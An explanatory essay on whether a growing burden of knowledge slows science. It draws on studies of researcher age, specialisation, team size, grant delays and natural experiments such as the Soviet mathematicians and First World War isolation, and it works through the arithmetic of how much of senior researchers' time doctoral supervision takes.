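Physicists developed quantum mechanics in those years. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Two years later he produced one of the first full versions of the new theory. Work at the research frontier no longer required much of what older physicists had spent years learning.

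Physics also became more theoretical during this period, and theorists tend to make their discoveries about four years younger than experimenters. This explains at most part of the dip in age, because the dip also appears among theorists and experimenters separately. Physics laureates also received their doctorates earlier during these years. Leading papers cited newer work, and an influx of young people did not produce the whole shift, because established physicists also began citing newer work.

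The episode is some of the best evidence for the burden of knowledge, although Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified the cause. A steadily ageing population can't explain why physicists became younger and then older, or why chemists did not follow the same path.

The episode also supports the objection that new knowledge can replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Before Copernicus and Kepler, astronomers had to master an elaborate system of circles moving on circles. Later astronomers could ignore most of it. Tools can also reduce how much researchers need to learn, since a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. If knowledge is so easy to discard or build into tools, training may have lengthened because universities and funders allowed it to, and they could shorten it again.

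The objection is right that the burden can fall, and Jones's model allows for that. But discoveries rarely make a whole body of learning unnecessary. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, and replacing a theory usually requires understanding it well enough to see what is wrong with it. In a century of Nobel Prizes, only one of the three sciences had a clear period when discoveries lightened the burden. Better tools probably keep training shorter than it would otherwise be, but laureates and inventors still became older.

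### Fewer generalists

Jones's patent data end in 1999 and cover only inventors. Two newer studies look for the same narrowing among scientists.

Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, sorted papers into 292 fields and called scientists generalists if no single field accounted for half of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 49 per cent in the 1960s to 36 per cent in the 2010s. Most scientists stayed in the same category throughout their careers, so the decline came largely from newcomers being more likely to start as specialists.

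The same group later took account of how much each person publishes. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows with their number of papers. When Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, doubled his number of papers, his number of fields grew by about 65 per cent. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist physicist, it grew by about 17 per cent. Among 3 million scientists who published between 1900 and 2020, the share of strong generalists fell in all ten disciplines, most steeply in the natural sciences.

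These findings agree with Jones's, but the size of the decline is uncertain because both studies sort old papers into a modern list of fields. Subjects that now have separate names were often a single subject in 1920, so a scientist of that time may look broader than they would have seemed to colleagues.

Lin and colleagues found that scientists also tend to resemble their doctoral supervisors in breadth. Specialisation may therefore spread through imitation. A student who could have learned more might still stay within one field because the supervisor did.

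### Waiting for a first grant

The delay has grown much faster in medical research. To run an independent laboratory, an American biomedical scientist usually needs an R01, the main research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ronald Daniels (2015) reports in *A generation at risk* that the average age at which scientists with PhDs received their first R01 or equivalent rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 42.1 in 2013. For those with medical degrees, it rose from under 38 to over 45. Researchers aged 36 or younger led 18 per cent of R01 projects in 1983 and 3 per cent in 2010.

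For PhDs the delay grew by about two years a decade, three times as fast as the age at first patent. It is hard to believe that medical knowledge alone became so much harder to learn in one generation. The age at which these scientists finished their final degree also barely changed. Most of the delay came between the degree and the first faculty job, and some came between the job and the grant.

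Daniels, then president of Johns Hopkins University, doubts that young scientists need the extra years to master their subjects. He points out that knowledge had been growing for centuries while universities still trusted young people with their own laboratories, and that computers have made knowledge easier to find. He gives more weight to a shortage of jobs. Most laboratories rely on trainees to do the research, so successful professors train far more scientists than there are posts to fill. An NIH report described the years after a doctorate as a "holding pattern" in which researchers collect publications and wait for a vacancy.

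Applicants also need preliminary results, which are difficult to produce without a grant. But bias against young applicants looks like a minor cause. Those aged 45 or under had a lower success rate than older applicants in 20 of 21 years, but the gap was never more than 3 percentage points.

Earlier figures suggest that the delay has nearly stopped growing. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* gives the average age at which PhDs received a first NIH grant as lead investigator as 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. It also repeats projections that the age of new grant holders could reach 48 or even 54 by 2016. Daniels's figure for 2013, which uses a slightly different definition, is only 0.4 years above the 2004 figure. A queue can stop lengthening when the number of applicants or jobs changes. If the delay mainly reflected a growing stock of knowledge, we would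 expect it to have kept growing.

The ages of first-time grant holders are therefore poor evidence for the burden of knowledge. The delay still does science some harm, because people spend their thirties working on a supervisor's projects instead of their own. Employers pay researchers during those years, so the years count as research effort, unlike time spent at university.

### Older scientists and older references

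An ageing workforce might slow science down even if discoveries were no harder to make or prepare for. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues published a study of this possibility in *Science* in 2026. The study followed 12.5 million scholars who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, and measured age by years since a scientist's first publication (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*).

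The average age of the work that scientists cite rises by about one month for every year of their careers, a pattern called the "nostalgia effect". Older scientists more often combine ideas that nobody had connected before, but their papers score lower on the disruption index.

*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that the average reference is eight years old at the start of a forty-year career and twelve at the end. The paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared just before the scientist's own first publication. Older scientists were more likely to contrast their work with that of younger colleagues, which the researchers interpret as criticism. Fields with more older scientists took up new topics more slowly.

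Causation in that last result could run in either direction, because newcomers may avoid a field that has already run out of new topics. Cui and colleagues found that ageing came before the slowdown more often than after it, but said they could not establish a cause.

For the 2026 paper, the researchers looked for natural experiments, meaning events that change one group's circumstances for reasons unrelated to its research. One was the end of compulsory retirement at 70 for American professors in 1994. The researchers reported that American papers afterwards cited older work relative to British ones. They also studied scientists who moved to another university and so met unexpected collaborators. Their earlier study found that scientists who moved cited newer work than those who stayed. But people choose when to move, and those who want new ideas may be more likely to move.

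The retirement result is weak. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the gap between the United States and Britain was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. When they extended the comparison, they found no break in 1994. References had been getting older in both countries for decades. In Web of Science, which they consider more reliable than the database behind the *Science* paper, the average age of references from 1995 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. France, Germany and Switzerland still require professors to retire but do not have higher disruption scores than the United States.

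The comparison between countries also casts doubt on the index. The *Science* paper contrasts disruptive young workforces, such as those of China and India, with older ones in America and Britain. Larrègue and Gingras plotted the same data and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top, with more than 55 per cent of their papers counted as disruptive, compared with 27 per cent in China. Scientists in all three countries had been publishing for about the same length of time. Different citation habits in small or poorly funded research systems are a likelier explanation than exceptional creativity.

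*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) repeated the analysis of disruption and age with several other citation measures, and most of them also fell as scientists aged, though less steeply. But if scientists write longer reference lists as they gain experience, that alone would lower the disruption index. The evidence that scientists change what they cite as they age is much stronger than the evidence for any decline in the quality of their ideas.

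Other evidence is more favourable to older researchers. In a 2008 preprint of the study that reported the NIH ages, professors who were still publishing produced the most papers in their fifties and kept up that rate until retirement. Bruce Weinberg said in *Breakthrough scientific discoveries no longer dominated by the very young* (2011) that an ageing workforce is less worrying if scientists can still make great discoveries later in life. That is true of individuals, but Jones's estimates are less reassuring about the whole profession. More great discoveries now come from people over 50 partly because there are more people over 50.

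The burden of knowledge may also be part of the reason the scientific workforce is ageing. If newcomers train for longer, scientists will on average be older when they do their work. Older scientists who remain attached to what they read early in their careers would then add to the delay caused by longer training.

### Competition for jobs and credit

Jones's main argument against rival explanations is that training lengthened while expertise narrowed. Suppose people used to study for four years and master half of their field, so learning all of it would have taken eight. If their successors study for five years and master only a third, learning all of it would take fifteen. By this reasoning, the amount to learn must have grown, whatever else changed.

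The calculation assumes that people spend the extra years learning. A researcher who waits three years for a job has a longer apprenticeship without necessarily having more to learn. Competition for jobs can also narrow expertise, because committees count publications, and Lin and colleagues found that generalists produced substantially fewer papers a year throughout their careers. A crowded job market could therefore make scientists both older and narrower even if they needed to know no more than before.

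Jones also considered whether people train for longer to build the reputation they need to win grants. He replied that Nobel-winning economists also became older, although they seldom need large grants. That answers the point about grants but not the one about jobs, since economists also compete for university posts.

Inventors are a better test, because most work for companies and don't have to wait for a professor to retire. Their age at first patent rose in every type of organisation Jones examined, and solo inventors changed fields less often. Credential inflation could still affect them if companies began to demand doctorates for work that people with first degrees used to do. But it would not explain why expertise is narrower, and teams larger, in fields that build on the most earlier knowledge.

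Teams may also have grown for other reasons. Particle physicists need many colleagues because their machines are enormous, and cheaper travel and communication have made it easier to work with people elsewhere. Scientists may also give authorship to colleagues they would once have only thanked. Expensive equipment cannot explain why teams also grew in the social sciences and among people who patent furniture. Generous credit is a less likely cause for patents than for papers, because an American company risks losing a patent that names the wrong inventors. Easier communication is harder to rule out, since it would have affected every field at about the same time.

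## Natural experiments on access to the research frontier

The possible causes of longer training, narrower expertise and larger teams all changed over the same decades, so even a much longer record of the trends could not separate their effects.

A natural experiment can sometimes isolate the effect of a sudden event. Economists compare researchers affected by the event with others who weren't, before and after it happened. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as email, drops out of the comparison. The method fails if something else affected only one group at the same time, so each study has to rule out other causes.

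### Soviet mathematics and the size of teams

The Soviet Union was a leading power in mathematics, but it isolated its mathematicians. They needed permission to travel or publish abroad, and the authorities read their letters. These barriers fell around 1990. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

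Western mathematicians suddenly had more to learn before reaching the research frontier, but much more in some subfields than in others. Compared with Americans, Soviet mathematicians had published heavily on integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, and very little on geometry, manifolds and commutative algebra. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) compares these two groups of subfields using 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010. It excludes all papers with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet colleagues could not affect the result.

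| Average number of authors per paper | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields where Soviet work was strong | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Subfields where Soviet work was weak | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

If teams in the first group had grown by only 23 per cent, they would have averaged 1.65 authors after 1990. The actual average was 8 per cent higher, and a statistical model that accounts for differences between subfields and years produces the same estimate. The gap between the groups had been stable for the two decades before 1990, so the later growth does not simply continue an old trend.

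Expertise narrowed as well. The number of topics an author had published on in the previous five years fell by 7 per cent in the Soviet-strong subfields, relative to the others. When Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the relative fall was only 1 per cent, so most of the narrowing seems to have come from new people entering these subfields rather than from established mathematicians working on fewer topics.

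Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, and the added competition for jobs might have led people to team up to spread their risk over more papers. To check this, the three economists looked at journals published in Japan, where hardly any Soviet mathematicians settled. Teams in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong still grew by about 7 per cent more than in the others. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), the published version of the study, adds that the effect in different countries was unrelated to the number of Soviet scholars living there.

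This is more direct evidence for the burden of knowledge than any trend in team size, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The main comparison covers only six subfields. The effect drops to between 4 and 5 per cent with broader definitions of "Soviet-strong", and it is no longer statistically significant when all 33 subfields are included on a sliding scale of Soviet strength. The effect also took about eight years to become clear, and then kept growing. A slow response makes sense if the adjustment depends on a new generation of students, but it also means that other causes had more time in which they could have affected the result.

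Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the Soviet release accounts for 24 per cent of the growth of teams in the affected subfields, or 8 of the 33 percentage points. They are wary of applying this figure elsewhere because mathematicians work in unusually small teams, and because researchers may absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one.

### More mathematicians, but few extra papers

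The same event exposed American mathematicians to competition from Soviet mathematicians as well as to their theorems. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, including 336 who moved to the United States. Those 336 published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about seven for established American mathematicians.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) scored 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their earlier subjects matched those of Soviet mathematicians, and tracked their publications. Americans whose subjects matched completely published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than those with no match. Over 17 years, that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of an average American mathematician's output. Few lost that much, because hardly anyone matched completely. Among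 the ten most prolific Americans, scores ranged from roughly zero to 0.63.

The number of papers that reached the most-cited tenth for their year also fell, by about a fifth, among the quarter of Americans with the highest scores. It barely changed among the quarter with the lowest scores. Americans who wrote papers with the newcomers avoided this loss, but even they did not produce more top papers than before.

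Young mathematicians were the most likely to stop publishing, and the main reason seems to be a shortage of faculty jobs. American mathematics departments that award doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in 1990–91 and only 6,147 four years later. The head of Harvard's department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the arriving mathematicians, and all of them refused.

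The effects extended to the next generation. Students supervised by a Soviet émigré went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Students of Americans with Soviet-style interests, a far larger group, published fewer. Supervisors evidently matter for their students' later careers, as Fabian Waldinger also found for doctoral students in Nazi Germany whose professors had to leave.

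Borjas and Doran used earlier career patterns to predict that the Americans would publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999 if nothing changed. The Americans and émigrés together published about 9,250 a year. This suggests that λ in the idea production function is well below 1, at least in the short run. Adding excellent researchers achieves little if the number of posts and readers' attention stay fixed.

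Counting papers may exaggerate the point. If journals print a fixed number of pages, they will publish about as many papers even if the mathematics improves. Borjas and Doran found that citations to the émigrés' papers more than made up for those the Americans lost, although the net gain was too small to be statistically significant.

Competition for jobs explains at least part of the Americans' losses. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés settled, and Japan, which received seven, showed none. The exhaustion of low-hanging fruit can't fully explain this pattern. Soviet mathematicians may already have proved the theorems that Americans were hoping to prove, but news of a proof reaches every country, so Japan should have had losses too. The Japanese result also supports Agrawal and colleagues' argument, because teams grew in Japanese journals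 even though Japanese mathematicians were not being crowded out.

### A cheap motion sensor

Tools can lighten the burden of knowledge, as the electron microscope does for biologists, and may also change who a team needs. In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a video game accessory that tracks players' movements. Hackers adapted it for other uses within days, and motion sensing suddenly became cheap.

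In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis (2018) used the hack to study how the cost of technology affects who joins a research team. She found that cheap sensors replaced specialists in the area and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part. A physiotherapy researcher, for example, could now record how patients walk without a colleague who knew how to build a tracking system.

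However, cheaper tools don't necessarily make teams smaller, because other specialists may fill the vacated places. The finding also comes from a single device and concerns who took part in the research, not its quality.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Researchers who cite the newest and best work tend to write more influential papers, but that does not prove that access to such work helps them. According to VoxEU's account of the problem, highly productive scientists may simply cite each other, as the founders of quantum mechanics did in the 1920s.

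The First World War separated scientists from work they had relied on. According to the arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime partners until 1926 and kept them out of most international conferences.

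Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, which suggests that they were unaware of the new work, not that they refused to credit it.

When the war cut scientists off from enemy research, some fields lost much more than others. Before the war, nearly a third of American biochemists' citations to top research were to work from countries that became the enemy, mostly Germany, while American biologists relied mainly on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer of the new scientific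 terms that later appeared in patents, such as "magnetron".

The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. More productive scientists also lost far more output than less productive ones.

Iaria and colleagues tested several other ways the war could have disrupted science. The results hardly changed when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die at a higher rate. Scientists who read German papers might also have bought German chemicals and instruments, which would have become scarce too. However, the effect remained when they compared scientists in the same field and on the same side of the war, so a shortage of supplies is a less likely explanation.

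These findings complicate the idea that new knowledge is a burden. The scientists isolated by the war had less new work to keep up with, yet they discovered less. This shows that past discoveries help with later ones, at least when they are recent and very good. It does not show whether that help outweighs the exhaustion of good ideas, so the sign of χ (chi) in Benjamin Jones's model remains unknown.

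### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers may know a field's latest results and still find it hard to enter. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early with areas whose leading researchers were still alive. Early deaths are a useful natural experiment because they rarely have anything to do with the state of the field.

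After the scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the area, while other researchers published more. An earlier version of the study, covering 452 deaths, found an 8.6 per cent increase among non-collaborators. Azoulay and colleagues found that many of these authors had not worked in the area before. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

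If an area had run out of good ideas, newcomers should not have been able to do such influential work there. The burden of knowledge cannot explain why they had stayed out, since the amount to learn did not fall when the leader died. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader. Azoulay and colleagues also found that, even after a leader died, newcomers avoided areas where the remaining scientists were hostile to outside ideas or controlled the resources.

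Most of the newcomers had presumably trained for years in a neighbouring subject, so the result does not mean that training is unnecessary. Their papers may have been highly cited partly because the field was changing direction and many authors were looking for new work to cite.

### Sudden events and a gradual decline

A barrier to entry always slows science, but it can make research productivity fall over decades only if it keeps rising. Journals now reach scientists almost instantly, so the kind of isolation that hurt American biochemists in 1917 cannot explain the modern decline. Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty of access today is picking out the best work from the millions of papers published each year. That has probably become harder. It is unclear whether leading scientists control their fields more tightly than they used to, because the evidence from their deaths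 shows only that such control exists.

The amount researchers must learn tends to keep rising, so the Soviet result is the easiest to extend to a long-run trend. But although larger teams are a sign of the burden, their size doesn't measure how much the burden reduces output. If two specialists together achieve twice as much as one generalist alone, output per researcher has not fallen. To attribute part of β to the burden, economists would need to know how many discoveries the need for teams prevents, which the Soviet studies did not measure.

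The low-hanging fruit explanation is even harder to test with natural experiments. The ideal event would use up a field's easy discoveries without adding to what new researchers must learn, but the results that solve the easy problems are usually the ones the next generation has to study.

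## How much of senior researchers' time training takes

If newcomers have more to learn each decade, they may also need more teaching, and established researchers may have to spend a growing share of their time on training, which leaves less for their own work. Benjamin Jones's data can't show whether this is happening, because he measured how long newcomers take to train but not how much time senior researchers spend teaching them.

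The claim that teaching takes up more and more of researchers' time comes mostly from essays and online discussions of stagnation, and it rests on reasoning more than data. Scientists take their knowledge with them when they retire, so each generation has to teach the next everything scientists want to keep. If knowledge grows faster than the profession's capacity to teach it, teaching leaves less time for research. In the extreme version of this argument, scientists spend nearly all their effort on teaching.

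Scientists already divide knowledge among more specialists and store it in books and tools that people use without fully understanding them. The extreme version assumes that they cannot keep doing either. If the number of specialists grows as fast as knowledge does, each has no more to learn than before, and each supervisor has no more to teach.

### The arithmetic of supervision

To illustrate how much of senior researchers' time training could take, suppose a field has 100 senior researchers. One in thirty retires each year, and their number grows by 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth rate of American research effort between the 1930s and the 2000s. The field then needs 7.6 new senior researchers a year, 3.3 to replace those who retire and 4.3 to grow.

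Training takes six years, and everyone who starts it stays in research, so six yearly intakes are in training at once. Later intakes have to be larger because they will join a larger field. This brings the total to 52 trainees, compared with 46 if every intake were the same size. If each trainee takes up a tenth of one senior researcher's working time, training takes up about 5 per cent of senior researchers' total working time.

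In general,

trainees per senior researcher = (g + d) × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

where g is the growth rate of the senior workforce, d is the share who retire each year, and T is the length of training in years. In a field that isn't growing, this comes to d × T. The table keeps the retirement rate and the tenth of a senior's time fixed, and varies growth and the length of training.

| Yearly growth of the senior workforce | Trainees per 100 seniors, six years' training | Share of senior time, six years' training | Share of senior time, twelve years' training |
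|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2% | 4% |
| 4.3% | 52 | 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 110 | 11% | 31% |
| 20% | 271 | 27% | 117% |

The last figure is impossible, so on these assumptions a field whose researchers train for twelve years cannot grow by 20 per cent a year, even if its senior researchers do nothing but teach. A similar limit could apply to AI agents if people had to supervise each one.

Doubling the length of training takes up somewhat more of senior researchers' time than doubling the growth rate. But training lengthens slowly, while a field can start hiring much faster within a few years. The age at which Nobel laureates received their highest degree rose by about four years over a century. At that pace, lengthening training from six years to ten would raise its share of senior time from 5.2 to 9.5 per cent, by less than half a percentage point a decade. A field that doubled its growth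 rate to 8.6 per cent would end up with almost the same share. Its senior researchers would also see no benefit at first, because they would have to teach the larger intakes for six years before any of those trainees became senior.

If a field's growth rate and the length of training stay the same, training takes a constant share of senior researchers' time. A steadily growing field therefore loses some research to training every year, but this loss can make research productivity fall decade after decade only if training keeps getting longer or each trainee takes up more and more of a supervisor's time.

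Longer training reduces senior researchers' time only slightly compared with the fall in research productivity it is supposed to explain. At 4.3 per cent growth, doubling training to twelve years would cut the share of time senior researchers have for everything else from 95 to 88 per cent, a loss of about 7 per cent, whereas American research productivity fell 41-fold. Training would have to take up more than half of senior researchers' working week to halve the time they have for other work.

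Each replacement takes more of senior researchers' time when some trainees leave research. If half of them leave at the end of their training, the field has to train twice as many, and the share of senior time spent on training rises from 5 to 10 per cent, or from 27 to 54 per cent at 20 per cent growth. Trainees who leave earlier take up less of that time, and graduates who move from a university to a company laboratory are still in research.

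### How many hours a student takes

A tenth of a senior researcher's time, or 160 hours in a 1,600-hour working year, is probably too high an estimate for training a typical doctoral student. *A Design Science Blueprint for an Orchestrated AI Assistant in Doctoral Supervision* (2025) puts the usual university allowance at about 50 to 80 hours per student per year.

Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht University found no good international figures, so in *Time for PhD supervision* (2019) she asked readers of the blog Crooked Timber how much time their departments allowed for supervising PhD students. The allowances they reported ranged from 24 hours a year in New Zealand to 108 at Uppsala in Sweden, shared between two supervisors. Several American academics said they had no allowance. One reader cited a large survey in which Australian academics reported a median of 60 hours per research student.

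Sixty hours is just under 4 per cent of a 1,600-hour year. If the illustration uses that figure, training takes 2 per cent of senior researchers' time when growth is 4.3 per cent, and 10 per cent when growth is 20 per cent.

Official allowances understate the work, though. The arts faculty at the University of Sydney allots the main supervisor 40 hours, but staff who answered a survey there reported a median of 50. The academic from Uppsala pointed out that meeting for an hour and reading for an hour each week takes 88 hours over a 44-week year, and he considered that very minimal supervision.

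Most of the replies came from the humanities and social sciences, but a scientist who trained at a British university said he had spent roughly 15 hours with his professor over three and a half years. He had learned from the laboratory's postdocs, researchers who have finished a doctorate but don't yet have a permanent post. Postdocs can therefore do most of the teaching in place of the professor, but it takes time they would otherwise spend on experiments.

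Surveys of professors' working time cover far more people, but they don't separate training from research. For *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,357 professors at about 150 major American research institutions. On average, the professors expected to work 49 hours a week over the next five years.

| Activity | Share of working time | Approximate hours a week |
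|---|---|---|
| Research, including supervising others | 37% | 18 |
| Teaching, and advising outside their own research | 27% | 13 |
| Administration | 16% | 8 |
| Raising money for research | 9% | 4 |
| Clinical work | 4% | 2 |
| Other | 7% | 3 |

In the survey, professors would count time spent teaching a doctoral student a laboratory technique as research. They would count advising a student on a thesis unrelated to their own research as teaching, along with undergraduate lectures. The survey therefore can't show whether training takes 2 or 20 per cent of professors' time.

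It does show that lost research time has strong explanations other than training. Administration and fundraising together take a quarter of the working week, about five times the share training takes in the main illustration. Professors with tenure, a permanent post, spent less time on research and fundraising than those without it. In the first ten years after tenure, extra administration, teaching and other duties accounted for about 80 per cent of that drop, and administration grew much more than teaching.

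These figures are forecasts rather than logged hours, and only about one in thirty invited professors completed the survey. Respondents closely resembled other professors in their publications and grants, but medical researchers were underrepresented. Myers and colleagues surveyed everyone at one time, so the comparison of professors before and after tenure is between different people, and the data can't show a trend across decades.

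### What happens when advisers take more students

If senior researchers had little more time to give, students in larger groups should do worse. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) tests this by comparing the size of each year's graduating class with the number of papers its members published over the next six years. It covers roughly 8,000 people who received economics doctorates from eight elite American universities.

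Each additional student brought 1.4 to 1.6 more papers in a list of 137 leading journals, about as many as the average graduate publishes. Of these, about 0.4 papers appeared in the top six journals. Angrist and Diederichs checked for crowding and found that the gain from an extra student barely changed as classes grew. Students whose advisers already had many other students did no worse. The economists concluded that these departments "have plenty of advising slack".

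That is good evidence against a shortage of supervision at the current size of these programmes. It is weaker evidence about rapid growth, because none of the departments tripled its intake. Departments may also admit more students in years when they have stronger applicants or more willing advisers, which would hide some of the harm. The study also measured only what students went on to publish, not whether advisers with heavy loads wrote fewer papers.

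The slack exists partly because a few people do most of the advising. The busiest tenth of advisers accounted for about half of all advising relationships, while the least busy half advised fewer than 10 per cent of graduates. If the same pattern held in the illustration, where training takes 5 per cent of senior time on average, the busiest tenth would spend about 26 per cent of their time on it and everyone else about 3 per cent. At 20 per cent growth, the busiest tenth could not continue to do half of the advising, because it would take more time than they have.

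Successful researchers do most of the advising, so the hours may understate how much research is lost. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used the same survey to estimate how productive professors believe they are. Professors were asked how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administration. By this estimate, a researcher at the 90th percentile within a broad field is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The answers concern hypothetical trades, and Bertolotti, Myers and Tham treat the spread as an upper bound.

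A much smaller spread would still matter. If the busiest tenth of advisers also produced half of their field's research, and that research fell in proportion to the time they lost, training that took 5 per cent of all senior hours would reduce senior researchers' output by nearly 15 per cent.

The field could avoid this by giving students to less productive researchers, but *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) found that doing so harms the students. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors because they were Jewish or because it considered them politically unreliable. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many other departments lost none. The dismissed professors had produced 47 per cent of the profession's output, weighted by citations.

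Waldinger compared students before and after the dismissals, both in departments that lost professors and in departments that did not. His data cover 690 people who received mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations and estimated the effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically vary.

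| Outcome for doctoral students | All students | Effect of one standard deviation better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The dismissals also left more students for each remaining professor, which alone might have caused the damage. But losing professors did not always lower a department's average quality. The technical university in Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, and the average quality rose because those who left had fewer citations than those who stayed. Such cases help separate the effect of professors' quality from the effect of their number. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger ruled out the smaller number of professors as the sole cause and recommended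 large doctoral programmes at a few excellent universities.

This agrees better with Angrist and Diederichs than it first appears to. When they compared whole departments over time, they found stronger evidence of a causal effect for an adviser's own research record than for any other adviser trait. The number of students an adviser had made no clear difference. Together, the studies suggest that a leading researcher can take on more students without harming them, but that a weaker researcher is a poor substitute.

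*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) finds that students of early-career advisers published more and were cited more than students of older advisers. Students of late-career advisers scored slightly higher on the disruption index, by 0.006. Students and advisers choose each other, so these gaps may reflect who ends up with whom. Still, the results give no reason to think that only the most senior researchers can train newcomers well.

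### What trainees give back

The main objection to the idea of a training burden is that trainees do much of the research. A professor who spends two hours a week with a doctoral student may get thirty hours of experiments in return.

*The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) gives rough figures for physics, in which doctoral students and postdocs spend 70 to 90 per cent of their time on research, and associate and full professors about 30 to 60 per cent. Suppose a trainee spends 80 per cent of the working year on research and takes up a tenth of a professor's year. The trainee's research then makes up for the professor's time if an hour of it is worth at least an eighth of an hour of the professor's. If the trainee takes up only 60 hours of the professor's year, the Australian figure, a twentieth is enough.

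Many trainees probably pass that test over a whole doctorate, though perhaps not in the first year, when they need the most correction. The test is harder to pass in subjects where a professor can't easily hand over part of a project. The head of a laboratory can give a student measurements to make, but a philosopher who supervises a thesis on a question outside their own research may gain little from the student's work.

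The UK Council for Graduate Education's *The Impact of Supervision on Research Quality* presents a 2024 survey of 5,174 supervisors at 141 institutions. About 80 per cent agreed that supervising improves the quality of their own research. The share was 84 per cent in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics, and 78 per cent in the arts and humanities.

Writing papers with students explains only part of this. In medicine and the life sciences, 94 per cent of supervisors do so at least occasionally, compared with 33 per cent in the arts and humanities, yet agreement was similarly high in both. Students may also bring new reading, criticism and questions. But the survey asked about the quality of research, not the quantity, so a supervisor could truthfully agree while publishing half as much. People who enjoy supervising may also have been more willing to answer.

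Economics offers some indirect evidence about how assistants affect output. Research assistants there do work such as cleaning data, and many later become researchers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) cites a finding by Jiang and Wang that generative AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with assistants and those without. This implies that economists with assistants had been more productive, but that may be because the most productive economists find it easier to get assistants.

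The share of economics working papers that credit a research assistant held steady from 2022 to 2026, while more authors disclosed using AI. Economists apparently still find assistants worth training. But a credit doesn't show how many hours the assistant worked or how long the economist spent explaining the task.

If trainees add more to a laboratory's output than the time spent training them takes away, a professor has good reason to train more people than the field will employ, as Daniels described in American biomedicine. The professor benefits even from trainees who later leave the field, though they do not add to its supply of senior researchers. Training can then take up much of senior researchers' time without reducing the laboratory's output, even if the subject has not become harder to learn.

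### Whether the burden has grown

None of these surveys shows that training takes more of senior researchers' time than it used to. The American one covers a single period. The British one has rounds in 2021 and 2024, but it recorded opinions. The share who thought supervision improved their research fell from 82 to 80 per cent, which is far too small a change to indicate a trend.

The closest evidence is counts of researchers. Petersen, Pavlidis and Semendeferi (2014), in *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science*, examined about forty years of data on American science. The number of graduate students grew by roughly 2.2 per cent a year, or 2.4-fold over forty years, and the number of postdocs by roughly 3.7 per cent a year, or 4.3-fold. Postdoc numbers grew faster than faculty, so professors had more postdocs each to look after, on average.

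Petersen and his co-authors infer that mentors now have less time for each trainee. If so, professors may spend the same total time on training as before, and the students lose out. Professors may also have passed much of the teaching to postdocs, as in the British laboratory. Having more trainees would increase the burden on professors only if the time they spend on each one had not fallen enough to offset the increase.

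The extra postdocs are also weak evidence that the frontier of knowledge is getting harder to reach. In the arithmetic above, the number of trainees per senior researcher rises if training gets longer, but it also rises if more trainees leave research or wait years for a job, as many do in biomedicine.

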